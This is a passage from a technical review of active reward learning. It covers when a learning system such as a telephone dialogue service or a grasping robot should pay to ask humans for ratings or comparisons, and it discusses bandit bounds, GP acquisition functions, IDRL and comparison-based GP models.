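A designer can also set the penalty for asking in advance and let the system learn when to ask. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a simulated medical agent loses 0.03 of its reward for each clinical finding it requests before making a decision, so a decision worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three requests. The agent requests facts about a patient rather than ratings of its own work, but the trade-off has the same form.

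### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first a workshop paper in 2016) includes the cost of feedback in the learning problem. At every step, the system chooses an action and whether to pay a cost $c$ to see the reward. The reward counts towards its total whether or not it pays to see it. The aim is to maximise total reward minus total payments. Two of the paper's simplifying assumptions suit the telephone service well: the answer arrives at once, and the system can ask only about what it has just done.

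Krueger and colleagues mostly analyze the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem where a system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. For the restaurant service, the options might be two ways of opening a call. They show that the best strategy is to ask for feedback for a while and then stop for good. Once asking isn't worthwhile, it won't become worthwhile later, because a system that doesn't ask will know no more at the next step and will have less time left to use anything it learns.

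Deciding when to stop is harder. Comparing the cost of one more rating with its expected benefit leads to stopping too early. Suppose one opening has succeeded in 8 of 10 calls and the other in 5 of 10. One more rating can't change which looks better, so its benefit appears to be zero, although another twenty might well reverse the order.

Krueger and colleagues estimate how many ratings in a row it would take to make the system prefer a different option. The system keeps asking while the cost of that many ratings is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to its current favourite. In tests with 10,000 rounds, this *mind-changing cost heuristic* never quite beat the alternatives but was more robust to changes in the cost per rating.

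The usual exploration methods fail completely here, as *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains. Optimism adds a bonus to the value of uncertain actions and treats the inflated values as correct. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and treats it as the truth. Under either method, the system acts at each step as if it already knew the rewards, so it never has a reason to accept a penalty for observing one.

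Schulze and Evans built a planner that simulates possible futures, including ones in which it accepts a penalty to get feedback. They compared it with simpler rules such as First-N, which asks for feedback the first $N$ times the system takes each action in each situation. On 25 small random problems, the planner's average return was 60.2, against 55.7 for First-N and 48.5 for a version of the mind-changing heuristic. On the largest problem, First-N scored 42.9 and the planner 32.9, because the planner could not simulate enough futures. Schulze and Evans say that First-N did well partly because the noise was similar throughout their test problems. Even so, always asking during an initial phase is a reasonable strategy, and much easier to build than a planner.

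A rating is also useless if it can't change what the system does. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, looked for the most useful rewards to label in recorded data when only a few labels are available. The best choices were rewards that guide the system along a good path and rewards that help it recover after leaving one. The confidence threshold and BALD both depend on how uncertain a prediction is, and not on whether the policy would change if the prediction were wrong.

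A rough argument shows how the number of questions a service should ask over its lifetime grows with the number of calls it handles. Suppose it asks in $m$ of its $T$ calls, and each question counts as a loss of $c$, for a total of $cm$. After $m$ ratings, its estimate of which option is better has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it may lose about that much in every call, or $T/\sqrt{m}$ in total. The sum of the two losses is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $(T/c)^{2/3}$, so a service with eight times as many calls should ask about four times as many questions.

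With that many questions, the total loss is proportional to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no method can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly. When feedback is free, the worst-case loss grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

These are worst cases, in which the options are almost equally good. If one is clearly better, far fewer questions are enough. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies a system that sees some information about each user before it acts. The paper's first algorithm keeps the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee when the environment changes in the worst possible way, but its loss grows only with the logarithm of $T$ if the environment is stable. It can also request feedback on options it did not choose, which a telephone service can't do. *The Price of Knowledge*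 (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) allows the price of feedback to differ between actions, and proves that a system still loses nothing by asking all its questions in an initial phase.

The restaurant service differs from these models in two ways that make it less sensible to stop asking for good. First, its policy keeps changing, so new kinds of call keep appearing. If the length scale is about right, the confidence threshold makes the service start asking again, because a call unlike any rated one has a predicted probability near 50%. Second, the service keeps learning from calls it doesn't ask about, using the predicted labels. Each question is therefore more valuable than in the bandit models, since one answer can affect the rewards of many later calls.

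### The first calls

With no ratings, the GP predicts 50% for every call, so the service would ask the first caller at any λ above 0.5. The phase of always asking makes a difference for the next few callers. If the kernel's amplitude is 2 and two callers in a row say yes after identical calls, the GP predicts 87% for another such call. At a threshold of 0.85, the service would then stop asking about that kind of call after two ratings. With an amplitude of 1, it would stop after five. The service estimates the amplitude from these same few ratings, so it could easily stop too soon.

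Houlsby and colleagues found a related problem. BALD sometimes did badly on the first few examples, probably because the kernel settings were fixed and the GP overfitted. They suggest choosing the first few examples at random and fitting the settings to the data. A telephone service that starts by asking every caller for feedback gets much the same protection, since it doesn't choose who calls.

Fifty calls worked for paid callers with one restaurant service, but other services may need a different number. It is safer to count answers than calls. If only 40% of callers reply, 50 calls bring in 20 ratings. The service should also wait until it has several ratings of each kind before lowering λ, because a run of identical answers can make the fitted function look flatter than it is. After a big change, such as a new speech recogniser, it makes sense to raise λ again for a while, because old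 ratings may no longer apply, even to calls whose numbers look familiar.

### Callers who do not answer

Su and colleagues ran their experiments with paid callers, and their procedure has no step for a caller who hangs up without answering. Leaving that call out of the policy's training is safer than using the predicted label, which is the simplest fallback. The service asked because the prediction was unreliable, and during the first few calls the label is close to random. Training on a wrong reward can waste several episodes instead of the one lost by leaving out the call.

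A low reply rate also makes questions less valuable. Suppose each question carries a 3-point penalty whether or not the caller replies, and half of callers reply. Asking then removes the error only half the time, so it is worthwhile only when the predicted probability is between 30% and 70%. If fewer than 30% of callers reply, asking is never worthwhile by this calculation, though it can still be early on because the ratings help with later calls.

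The more serious difficulty is that callers who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80% of calls of some type succeed, but only a quarter of satisfied callers stay to answer, compared with three quarters of dissatisfied ones. Of every 100 such callers, 20 say yes and 15 say no, so the reward model's estimate of the success rate converges to 57%. Asking more questions only reduces the variance around this wrong value, and since 57% is inside the interval, the service keeps asking. Baudry and colleagues assume that whether the system sees a piece of feedback is independent of the random part of that feedback. This assumption fails when satisfied callers are more likely to hang up. The service should record every unanswered question, and should never count silence as a yes or a no without evidence of what it usually means.

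Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study systems that sometimes cannot see their rewards, for instance because a human supervisor has gone home. The upper bound on the number of steps their algorithm needs is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing a reward, so halving that chance doubles the bound. In one test, the system moved around a grid and could keep a monitor switched on, losing 0.2 reward per step. Even when the monitor revealed the reward only 5% of the time, the system learned the best policy available to it, though much more slowly.

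Their algorithm assumes the worst possible value for rewards that stay hidden however often the system tries. A telephone service could do something similar by giving the GP a prior mean below zero, so that it predicts failure for any type of call that nobody has ever rated. This would steer the policy away from calls in which callers give up without leaving a rating. It would also penalise a type of call that works so well that everyone hangs up satisfied without rating it, so the service would need other evidence, such as a sample of follow-up calls, before relying on this prior.

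## Choosing which stored episodes to ask about

The grasping robot can delay asking the expert for ratings. Daniel and colleagues had it try 15 grasps in a row with its current policy and store the fingertip forces from each. Between batches, it decided which of the stored grasps, if any, the expert should rate.

### The nomination loop

The robot chooses its questions one at a time, as follows.

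1. It scores every stored grasp, including those the expert has already rated, with an *acquisition function*, a formula that ranks possible questions by how useful the answers should be. The grasp with the highest score becomes the nominee.
2. If the expert has already rated the nominee, the robot stops asking until the next batch.
3. If not, the robot calculates σ/√β. Here σ is the standard deviation of the GP's prediction for the nominee, and β is the noise variance, so √β is the standard deviation of the feedback noise. The robot stops unless this ratio exceeds the *noise-ratio threshold* κ.
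4. If the ratio is high enough, the robot repeats the grasp, the expert rates it, and the robot refits the GP. It then returns to step 1.

Daniel and colleagues write λ for this threshold, but κ avoids confusion with the dialogue system's confidence threshold.

Step 2 works only because the list of grasps is finite. If the robot could ask about any combination of forces, a point close to the best rated grasp would nearly always have slightly more variance and a higher score, so a rated grasp would almost never have the highest score. With a fixed list, a rated grasp often does. The robot could then move on to the runner-up, but Daniel and colleagues chose to stop there to ask fewer questions.

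The pseudocode in both of their papers gives the ratio in step 3 as σ/β, while the text gives it as σ/√β. The text must be right, because σ is a standard deviation and β is a variance, so σ/β would change with the expert's scale. For example, if the standard deviation is 40 points for the prediction and 20 for the noise, on a scale from −1000 to 1000, then σ/√β is 2 and σ/β is 0.1. If the expert gave the same judgements on a scale from −10 to 10, σ/√β would still be 2, but σ/β would be 10.

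The threshold κ sets a minimum for how much a rating would reduce the uncertainty about the grasp itself. A rating reduces the variance of the grasp's value from σ² to σ²β/(σ² + β). If $r$ is the ratio σ/√β, the rating removes a share $r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the variance, which is 50% for a ratio of 1, 69% for 1.5 and 90% for 3. Daniel and colleagues set κ to 3 on the real robot, so the robot asked only when one rating would remove at least 90% of the variance.

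The earlier example has two ratings, +1 for the episode at 0 and −1 for the episode at 2, and a noise variance of 0.1, so √β is 0.316. For an episode at 1, σ is 0.636 and the ratio σ/√β is about 2.0. For an episode at 0.1, σ is 0.314 and the ratio is about 1.0. If κ is 1.5, the robot may ask about the episode at 1 but not the one at 0.1. An episode at 5, far from both ratings, has a ratio of 3.2. No episode can have a higher ratio with these settings, because the variance never exceeds its prior value, so a κ of 4 would prevent every question.

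In their 2015 paper, Daniel and colleagues add β to σ² before taking the ratio. The ratios in the example become 2.2 and 1.4, so the decisions at κ = 1.5 stay the same. But the new ratio is never below 1, and a κ of 1.5 is easier to exceed because it corresponds to 1.1 under the 2014 definition. The two papers report the same experiments with the same κ settings, so it is unclear which definition the robot used.

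### Four ways to score a grasp

The robot uses the noise-ratio test to estimate how much it would learn about a grasp, and the acquisition function to decide whether the grasp is worth learning about. Daniel and colleagues tried four acquisition functions from *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the highest point of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or effort. The method fits a GP to the measurements so far and uses it to choose where to measure next. All four functions give high scores to grasps that might get high ratings. This makes some sense because the robot's policy is moving towards good grasps and will soon depend on the model's predictions for them.

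*Probability of improvement* is the probability that a grasp is better than the best one so far by at least a small margin ξ:

$$\text{PI}=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^+-\xi}{\sigma}$$

Here $f^+$ is the value of the best rated grasp. Since the size of the improvement doesn't affect the score, a near copy of the best grasp can easily outscore a strange grasp that might be far better. *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization* (Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas, 2010) describes this bias and the usual remedy, which is to raise ξ. The method's inventor suggested starting with a high ξ and lowering it over time, but a later researcher found that this worked no better than a constant ξ.

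*Expected improvement* takes the size of the gain into account. It averages the improvement over all the values the grasp might have, and counts anything below the margin as zero:

$$\text{EI}=(\mu-f^+-\xi)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z)$$

The symbol φ stands for the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. A grasp with a modest mean and a large variance can score well, because its chance of being excellent raises the score and its chance of being terrible doesn't lower it.

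The *upper confidence bound* is an optimistic estimate of the grasp's value, a set number of standard deviations above the mean:

$$\text{UCB}=\mu+c\,\sigma,\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{n^{d/2+2}\,\pi^2}{3\delta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, $d$ is the number of features, and δ is a small probability that the designer chooses. With one feature, two ratings and a δ of 0.1, the multiplier $c$ is 3.2, and it grows slowly as ratings accumulate. With a multiplier this large, the score depends mostly on uncertainty, so the robot asks about grasps unlike any the expert has rated.

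The next table applies the three formulas to the two-rating example. In it, ξ is 0.01 and $f^+$ is 0.90, the predicted mean of the best rated episode. The robot has stored three unrated episodes.

| Episode at | Expert's rating | Mean | σ/√β | PI | EI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.115 | 1.87 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.104 | 1.87 |
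| 1 | none | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 2.06 |
| 5 | none | −0.01 | 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.097 | 3.22 |

Probability of improvement and expected improvement both select the episode at 0. The expert has already rated it, so the robot asks nothing. The upper confidence bound selects the episode at 5, which passes the noise-ratio test, so the robot asks about it. If the expert rates it 0 and the kernel settings stay the same, the upper confidence bound next selects the episode at 1, which also passes. If that rating is 0 too, it selects the already rated episode at 0, and the loop ends after two questions.

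The choice of $f^+$ can change these outcomes. Daniel and colleagues define it using the "best sample in the training set", which could mean that episode's predicted mean or its actual rating. If $f^+$ is the rating of 1 rather than the predicted mean of 0.90, expected improvement selects the episode at 5 instead, and the robot asks a question.

The fourth method, *GP-Hedge*, is a portfolio that chooses among the other functions. Each function $j$ has a running total $g_j$, which starts at zero, and puts forward its own nominee. The robot picks one function at random, with probability

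$$p(j)=\frac{\exp(\eta g_j)}{\sum_i \exp(\eta g_i)}$$

and uses that function's nominee. The setting η controls how strongly past success affects the choice. The queries therefore resemble those of whichever function has lately led to highly valued episodes.

Brochu and colleagues tested the method on three standard optimisation problems with two, three and six inputs, running each 25 times. A portfolio of nine functions beat each single function at almost every stage, although six of the nine were versions with settings the researchers expected to be worse.

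The robot's version is probably weaker because Daniel and colleagues update only the total of the function they picked. After each measurement, Brochu and colleagues add to every function's total the GP's new prediction for that function's nominee, so a good nominee raises its function's total even if it wasn't the one measured. With three functions and an η of 1, the robot's rule raises the chosen function's probability from 33% to 58% after a first nominee with a predicted value of 1, even if the other two nominees were equally good. Brochu and colleagues mention a standard correction for updating only the chosen function, which divides that function's reward by its probability of being chosen and sometimes picks at random, but the formulas for the robot don't include it.

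### Why the robot asks only about past grasps

In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the system can measure the function at any point. The robot can't, because its GP predicts ratings from fingertip forces, but the robot controls its joints. It lacks the information to work out which of the 15 joint settings to change to produce a given set of forces, and there may be no grasp that produces them.

A robot could get around this by learning a second model that predicts the forces from the joint settings. Daniel and colleagues decided against it because such a model would usually need far more grasps than the reward model.

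The trade-off is different when the second model is easier to learn. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots, whose settings affect physical outcomes such as the wearer's energy use. The system learns a model of how settings affect outcomes and a GP model of how much the wearer values those outcomes. It can then design a new trial for the wearer to judge. It searches over settings the robot can carry out rather than over outcomes, because an informative set of outcomes "may be unreachable". It gives a higher score to settings that should reduce uncertainty about the wearer's preferences, either directly or by improving the outcome model for later questions.

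In simulations with 30 artificial users, this method learned preferences from fewer trials than methods that considered only the information about preferences. Park and Collins have not yet tried it on people. They drew their artificial users from Gaussian processes with the same type of kernel as the reward model, so the simulated preferences had the smoothness that the model assumes.

### What a good policy needs to know

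Some grasps in a store of past episodes no longer matter. The value of a clumsy grasp from early in training may be very uncertain, but if the current policy would never repeat it, an exact rating changes nothing. In some of their simulated tests, Daniel and colleagues therefore let the robot ask only about episodes from the latest batch.

Their 2015 paper proposes a more direct solution called *expected policy divergence*, which scores a question by how much the answer would change the policy. The robot first computes the policy update using the current reward model. Then, for each stored episode, it adds a hypothetical expert rating one standard deviation above the prediction, refits the reward model, and computes the policy update again. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the two resulting policies.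 The hypothetical rating must differ from the prediction because a rating equal to the predicted mean would leave all the predicted rewards unchanged.

The robot asks about the episode with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. (The 2015 paper calls this threshold κ, but it is unrelated to the noise ratio.) A clumsy old grasp scores near zero no matter how uncertain its value is, so the robot no longer has to choose only from the latest batch.

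Expected policy divergence has two weaknesses. It is slow, because it requires a trial policy update for every episode under consideration. It also measures how much the policy would change, not how much it would improve. If the robot could settle on either of two very different grips that work equally well, an episode whose rating would decide between them gets a high score, even though the choice makes no difference.

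*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that fetches food for a person to illustrate what information is needed to choose a policy. The robot has time for only four steps, and walls block some of the routes. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and an ear of corn. The robot doesn't know which the person likes, but it can ask for a rating of any of them. Two routes are worth considering, one that collects the cherry and the apple and one that collects the cherry and the corn.

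To choose between the two routes, the robot needs ratings for only the apple and the corn. Both routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the values of those two foods don't affect the choice. A system designed to learn an accurate reward model would ask about all four foods.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that there are exceptions. A biologist studying what an animal values wants to know the reward function for its own sake, including the rewards in places the animal avoids.

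### Asking about the difference between two policies

Lindner and colleagues turned the food example into a general method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). It has three parts.

The first part is a short list of policies that could be the best. IDRL draws a complete reward function at random from the GP, finds the best policy for it, and repeats this several times. Each policy on the list is therefore the best one for some reward function that is plausible given the ratings so far. With the GP version, Lindner and colleagues usually kept five candidates and replaced them after every answer.

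Next, IDRL finds the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. A policy's total reward, or *return*, is the sum over all situations of how often the policy visits the situation times the reward there. If $v$ lists how much more often policy 1 visits each situation than policy 2 does, and Σ is the GP's table of variances and covariances for the rewards, then

$$\text{Var}\left[G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)\right]=v^\top\Sigma\,v$$

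Situations that both policies visit equally often have a zero in $v$, so their rewards drop out.

Finally, IDRL chooses the question that would reduce this variance the most. For a rating of a single situation $q$, with noise variance β, the reduction is

$$\frac{\left(v^\top\Sigma_q\right)^2}{\Sigma_{qq}+\beta}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ is the column of the table for $q$.

Suppose the reward for each food has a variance of 1, independently of the others, and the noise variance is 0.1. The difference between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, so its variance is 2. Rating the apple reduces this variance to 1.09, and then rating the corn reduces it to 0.18. Rating only the cherry or the pear would leave it at 2. If the GP's kernel gave cherries a high similarity to apples but not to corn, a question about the cherry would also be useful, because $\Sigma_q$ would link the cherry's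 reward to the apple's.

Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the question that reveals most about which policy is best. They rejected this because it requires tracking every possible policy and wastes questions on choosing between policies that are about equally good. Using the difference in return between policies avoids the weakness of expected policy divergence, because if two different policies almost certainly have equal returns, the difference has little variance left to reduce.

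The same formulas apply whenever the answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, so a person can rate a single situation, a short clip or a whole episode. Comparisons between two clips fit this form only approximately.

Two of the test problems show where other methods waste questions. In one, the system moves along a row of 20 positions and can choose its direction only in the second half, so ratings of the first half are much less useful. In the other, the system chooses between two branches and then drifts back and forth at random along the chosen one. Every position on the lower branch has a reward of 0.8, while rewards on the upper branch rise to 0.91 but average only 0.62. An acquisition function that looks for the highest reward leads the system to ask about the upper branch, even though the lower one is the better choice. This problem matters less for the grasping robot,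 because its expert rates each grasp as a whole, but it could still matter for a grip that works very well on one attempt in five.

The clearest results come from a test by Lindner and colleagues in which a simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant", had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of the robot's behaviour, and all the methods chose from clips that covered the whole corridor. The table gives each method's *regret* after 20 ratings, meaning how far the return of its learned policy fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

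| How the system chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies after every rating | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies chosen only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, where the early policies spent their time, and then about clips farther along the corridor as the policy improved. The methods that aimed for an accurate reward model or a high reward did no better than random choice. In the smaller test problems, IDRL's reward model usually had a higher average error over all situations than those of the other methods, but its policies were better.

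IDRL's advantage was smaller in a driving simulator, where it was only slightly ahead of the method that seeks the most information about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural network in place of the GP. This version learned faster on average across eight simulated movement tasks, but in a few of them it did worse than asking questions at random.

The main drawback is computing time, because finding the candidate policies means solving several reinforcement-learning problems. The full method took about 40 hours in the corridor, compared with two or three hours for the other methods. Choosing the candidates only once reduced the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. Such delays would be a problem for a person waiting beside a robot, though they don't matter when the expert is simulated.

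IDRL also assumes that episodes are easy to run and that only the questions need to be limited. A simulator can run each candidate policy many times to find which situations it visits, but a real robot hand would have to perform all those grasps. A reward model that is accurate only where it affects the current choice may also be of little use for the next task. If the grasping robot had asked only the questions that helped it choose between two ways of holding the box, its reward model might not have transferred so well to the pestle.

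### A guarantee on the number of questions

None of these methods has a proven limit on how many questions it will need. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which a person looks at a situation and an action and says whether the action is good or bad. The true reward is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one.

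The proof depends on three main assumptions. First, the system has a family of functions that includes the true probability of the answer "good" for every situation and action. Second, this probability is always more than some margin Δ away from one half. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, whatever the action, then Δ is 0.3. Third, the environment either has a limited number of distinct situations or follows a particular linear model.

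The method has two phases. In the first, the system explores without any reward, giving itself a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and stores everything it sees. In the second, it picks questions from the stored data. It scores each possible question by the largest disagreement about it between any two functions in the family that nearly agree on all the questions picked so far. This score plays the same role as the GP's variance and likewise doesn't depend on the answers, so the system can pick all its questions in advance and ask them in one batch. It then fits a function to the answers, labels each action good or bad, and plans a policy using the stored data.

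Unlike the robot, Kong and Yang's system doesn't have to learn the policy and the reward model together. Its first phase explores the environment so thoroughly that the stored episodes are bound to include good behaviour.

The number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{H\,\dim^2}{\Delta^2}$$

multiplied by a constant and some logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and dim measures the complexity of the family of functions. For a linear model, dim is roughly proportional to the number of features. Twice as many features, or half the margin, therefore means about four times as many questions.

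The number of questions doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is or how close to perfect the policy has to be. The policy's required accuracy doesn't matter because the reward is yes-or-no. Once the estimated probability is within Δ of the truth for every action in the store, it is always on the correct side of one half, so all the labels are right and further questions could not improve them.

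If the policy's return may fall short of the best possible by at most $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes in the first phase grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many episodes but no more questions. For an environment with $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the leading term is $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 steps, 100 situations, 4 actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, that is 400 million episodes before constant factors.

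Kong and Yang needed far less than these upper limits in a small simulation. Their method found a policy within 0.02 of the best after about 70 questions, compared with about 200 for a system that didn't choose its questions actively. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment, with a Δ of 0.05. So in practice, more questions improved accuracy until the labels were all correct.

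The limit on the number of questions is also loose. With 10 steps, a dim of 10 and a Δ of 0.3, the formula gives about 11,000 questions, while the grasping robot completed one of its trials with six ratings. The result is useful because it shows what the number of questions has to depend on in this setting. The dependence on Δ means that inconsistent users raise the limit sharply. Callers to the restaurant service would say yes after 54% of the invented "divisive" calls, so Δ could be at most 0.04. Since Δ has to hold everywhere, a single type of call like this would multiply the limit by more than 50.

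Kong and Yang left tests with neural networks and realistic tasks to future work. Their method would also need changes before it could run the restaurant service or the robot hand, where people judge whole episodes rather than individual actions. The exploration phase would be the hardest part to accept, because the service would have to handle a huge number of calls before asking anyone whether a call had gone well.

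## Asking for comparisons instead of ratings

The robot's expert and the restaurant service's callers judge one episode at a time. The alternative is to show a person two episodes and ask which is better. Daniel and colleagues accept that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but they chose ratings because a comparison, like a yes-or-no answer, gives only one bit of information and can't show how strong a preference is.

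The restaurant service has to ask for ratings, because a caller has made only one call and has nothing to compare it with. Comparisons suit robots and simulators, where one person can watch many episodes, and for chatbots they are a common form of feedback.

### Do people compare better than they score?

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because people are "assumed" to find them easier to give than scores.

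Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, and randomly assigned each person either to estimate a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. To compare the two groups fairly, they turned the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. The last two tasks in the table have no right answer, so their error is how often people disagreed with each other.

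| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
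| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons converted from scores in all seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare two items by scoring each and picking the higher score. But judging a grasp is most like the two tasks with no right answer, where the advantage was only five points and two points. Converting scores to comparisons also discards the size of each difference, which Daniel and colleagues wanted the scores to provide.

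The evidence on whether comparisons are faster than ratings is mixed. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people watching videos of simulated robots gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The results probably differ because different parts of the task take up the time. Estimating the distance between two cities is slow, while seeing which of two pairs is farther apart is quick. With video, people spend most of their time watching, and a comparison requires two videos. Shah and colleagues also timed whole tasks, so if each item appeared in only one pair, the people comparing gave half as many answers as the people rating.

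People use rating scales unevenly. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which studied eight people, some put only one clip in certain rating categories, and participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. But they did not generally find rating difficult.

Shah and colleagues also analysed the choice mathematically. If people give $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error per item is proportional to $d\sigma^2/n$ for both kinds of question, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance for that kind. Comparisons are therefore more accurate if their noise is low enough. How low is unclear, because the upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. In practice, they recommend trying both kinds of question on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

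A slider between two episodes lets a person show how strongly they prefer one to the other. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), compared such a slider with a plain choice that included an "about equal" button. Users found the plain choice slightly but consistently easier. The two kinds of question did not differ significantly in the reward achieved.

A designer can also ask for both ratings and comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the border between good and bad. In its simulations, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The system first asked for ratings of 100 items, then used the rest of its budget on comparisons, mostly between highly rated items. At the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true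 scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either kind of question alone and over 0.9 with a mix.

That budget would allow 1,000 yes-or-no ratings of every item, far more than one person would give. Mixing also did not help in a simpler test where all items counted equally and the system chose its questions at random. The result is most relevant when many people judge the same items and only the best ones matter.

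### Fitting a GP to comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues give each episode a hidden reward $f$, as in the yes-or-no model. They assume in effect that a person's impression of each episode is off by Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the person picks the episode with the better impression. The noise in the difference then has variance $2\sigma^2$, so

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

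This is the same S-curve as before, applied to a difference, so the posterior again has no exact formula. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which is less accurate than expectation propagation but faster. It has two steps:

1. Find the most probable set of rewards given all the answers, and use it as the mean.
2. Measure how sharply the log probability curves downwards around that peak, and use the bell curve with the same curvature. Its covariance is $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix and $W$ is the curvature that comes from the answers.

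Every comparison involves two episodes, so $N$ comparisons produce a kernel matrix with $2N$ rows and columns.

Adding 5 to every reward would leave every difference, and so every probability, unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't reveal the overall level of the rewards. Bıyık and colleagues settle the level by picking an arbitrary reference point $\bar x$ and setting its reward to 0. The kernel becomes

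$$k(x,x')-k(x,\bar x)\,k(x',\bar x)$$

which is what the GP would use if someone had already rated the reference point 0 with no noise. They say that this adds no assumption, because anyone can shift a reward function up or down until it passes through 0 at that point. It does change the prior slightly. With an amplitude of 1, the difference in reward between the reference point and a distant episode has a variance of 1 instead of 2.

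The missing level matters when somebody has to decide whether the best action is good enough, but not when the robot only has to choose the best of several. A robot that has made only clumsy grasps could learn from comparisons which is the least clumsy, but not that all of them would drop the box. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, points out that ratings can enter the same GP in the way the reference point does, which would supply the level.

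The model also assumes that people consider every relevant feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each feature its own weight in each question. A weight of zero means the person did not consider the feature, so their answer provides no direct evidence about how much they value it.

### The most informative pair

The robot should ask the question whose answer is likely to tell it the most about the reward function. Measuring this directly would mean calculating how uncertain the robot would be about a whole function after each possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues avoid this using the fact that information is symmetric. The amount an answer $q$ would reveal about $f$ equals the amount that knowing $f$ would reveal about the answer:

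$$I(f;q)=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_f\left[H(q\mid f)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and both terms concern only a choice between two options. This is the quantity that BALD calculates for single episodes.

For a pair of episodes, everything depends on the difference $\delta=f(A)-f(B)$. Under the GP, $\delta$ follows a bell curve with mean and variance

$$m=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad v=\text{Var}f(A)+\text{Var}f(B)-2\,\text{Cov}\left(f(A),f(B)\right)$$

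Adding the person's noise to $v$ gives the predicted probability of A. The information gain, in a form that *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses to learn which vibrations a person likes, is then

$$h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+2\sigma^2}}\right)\right)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(m,v)}\left[h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. The first term is large if the robot can't predict the answer. The second is large if the person would be unsure as well. The best questions are therefore hard for the robot and easy for the person.

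An example shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose the noise variance $2\sigma^2$ is 1, and the robot has four unjudged grasps, each with a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 1. Two of them have such similar fingertip forces that their rewards have a covariance of 0.99. The rewards of the other two have a covariance of 0.

| | Near twins | Strangers |
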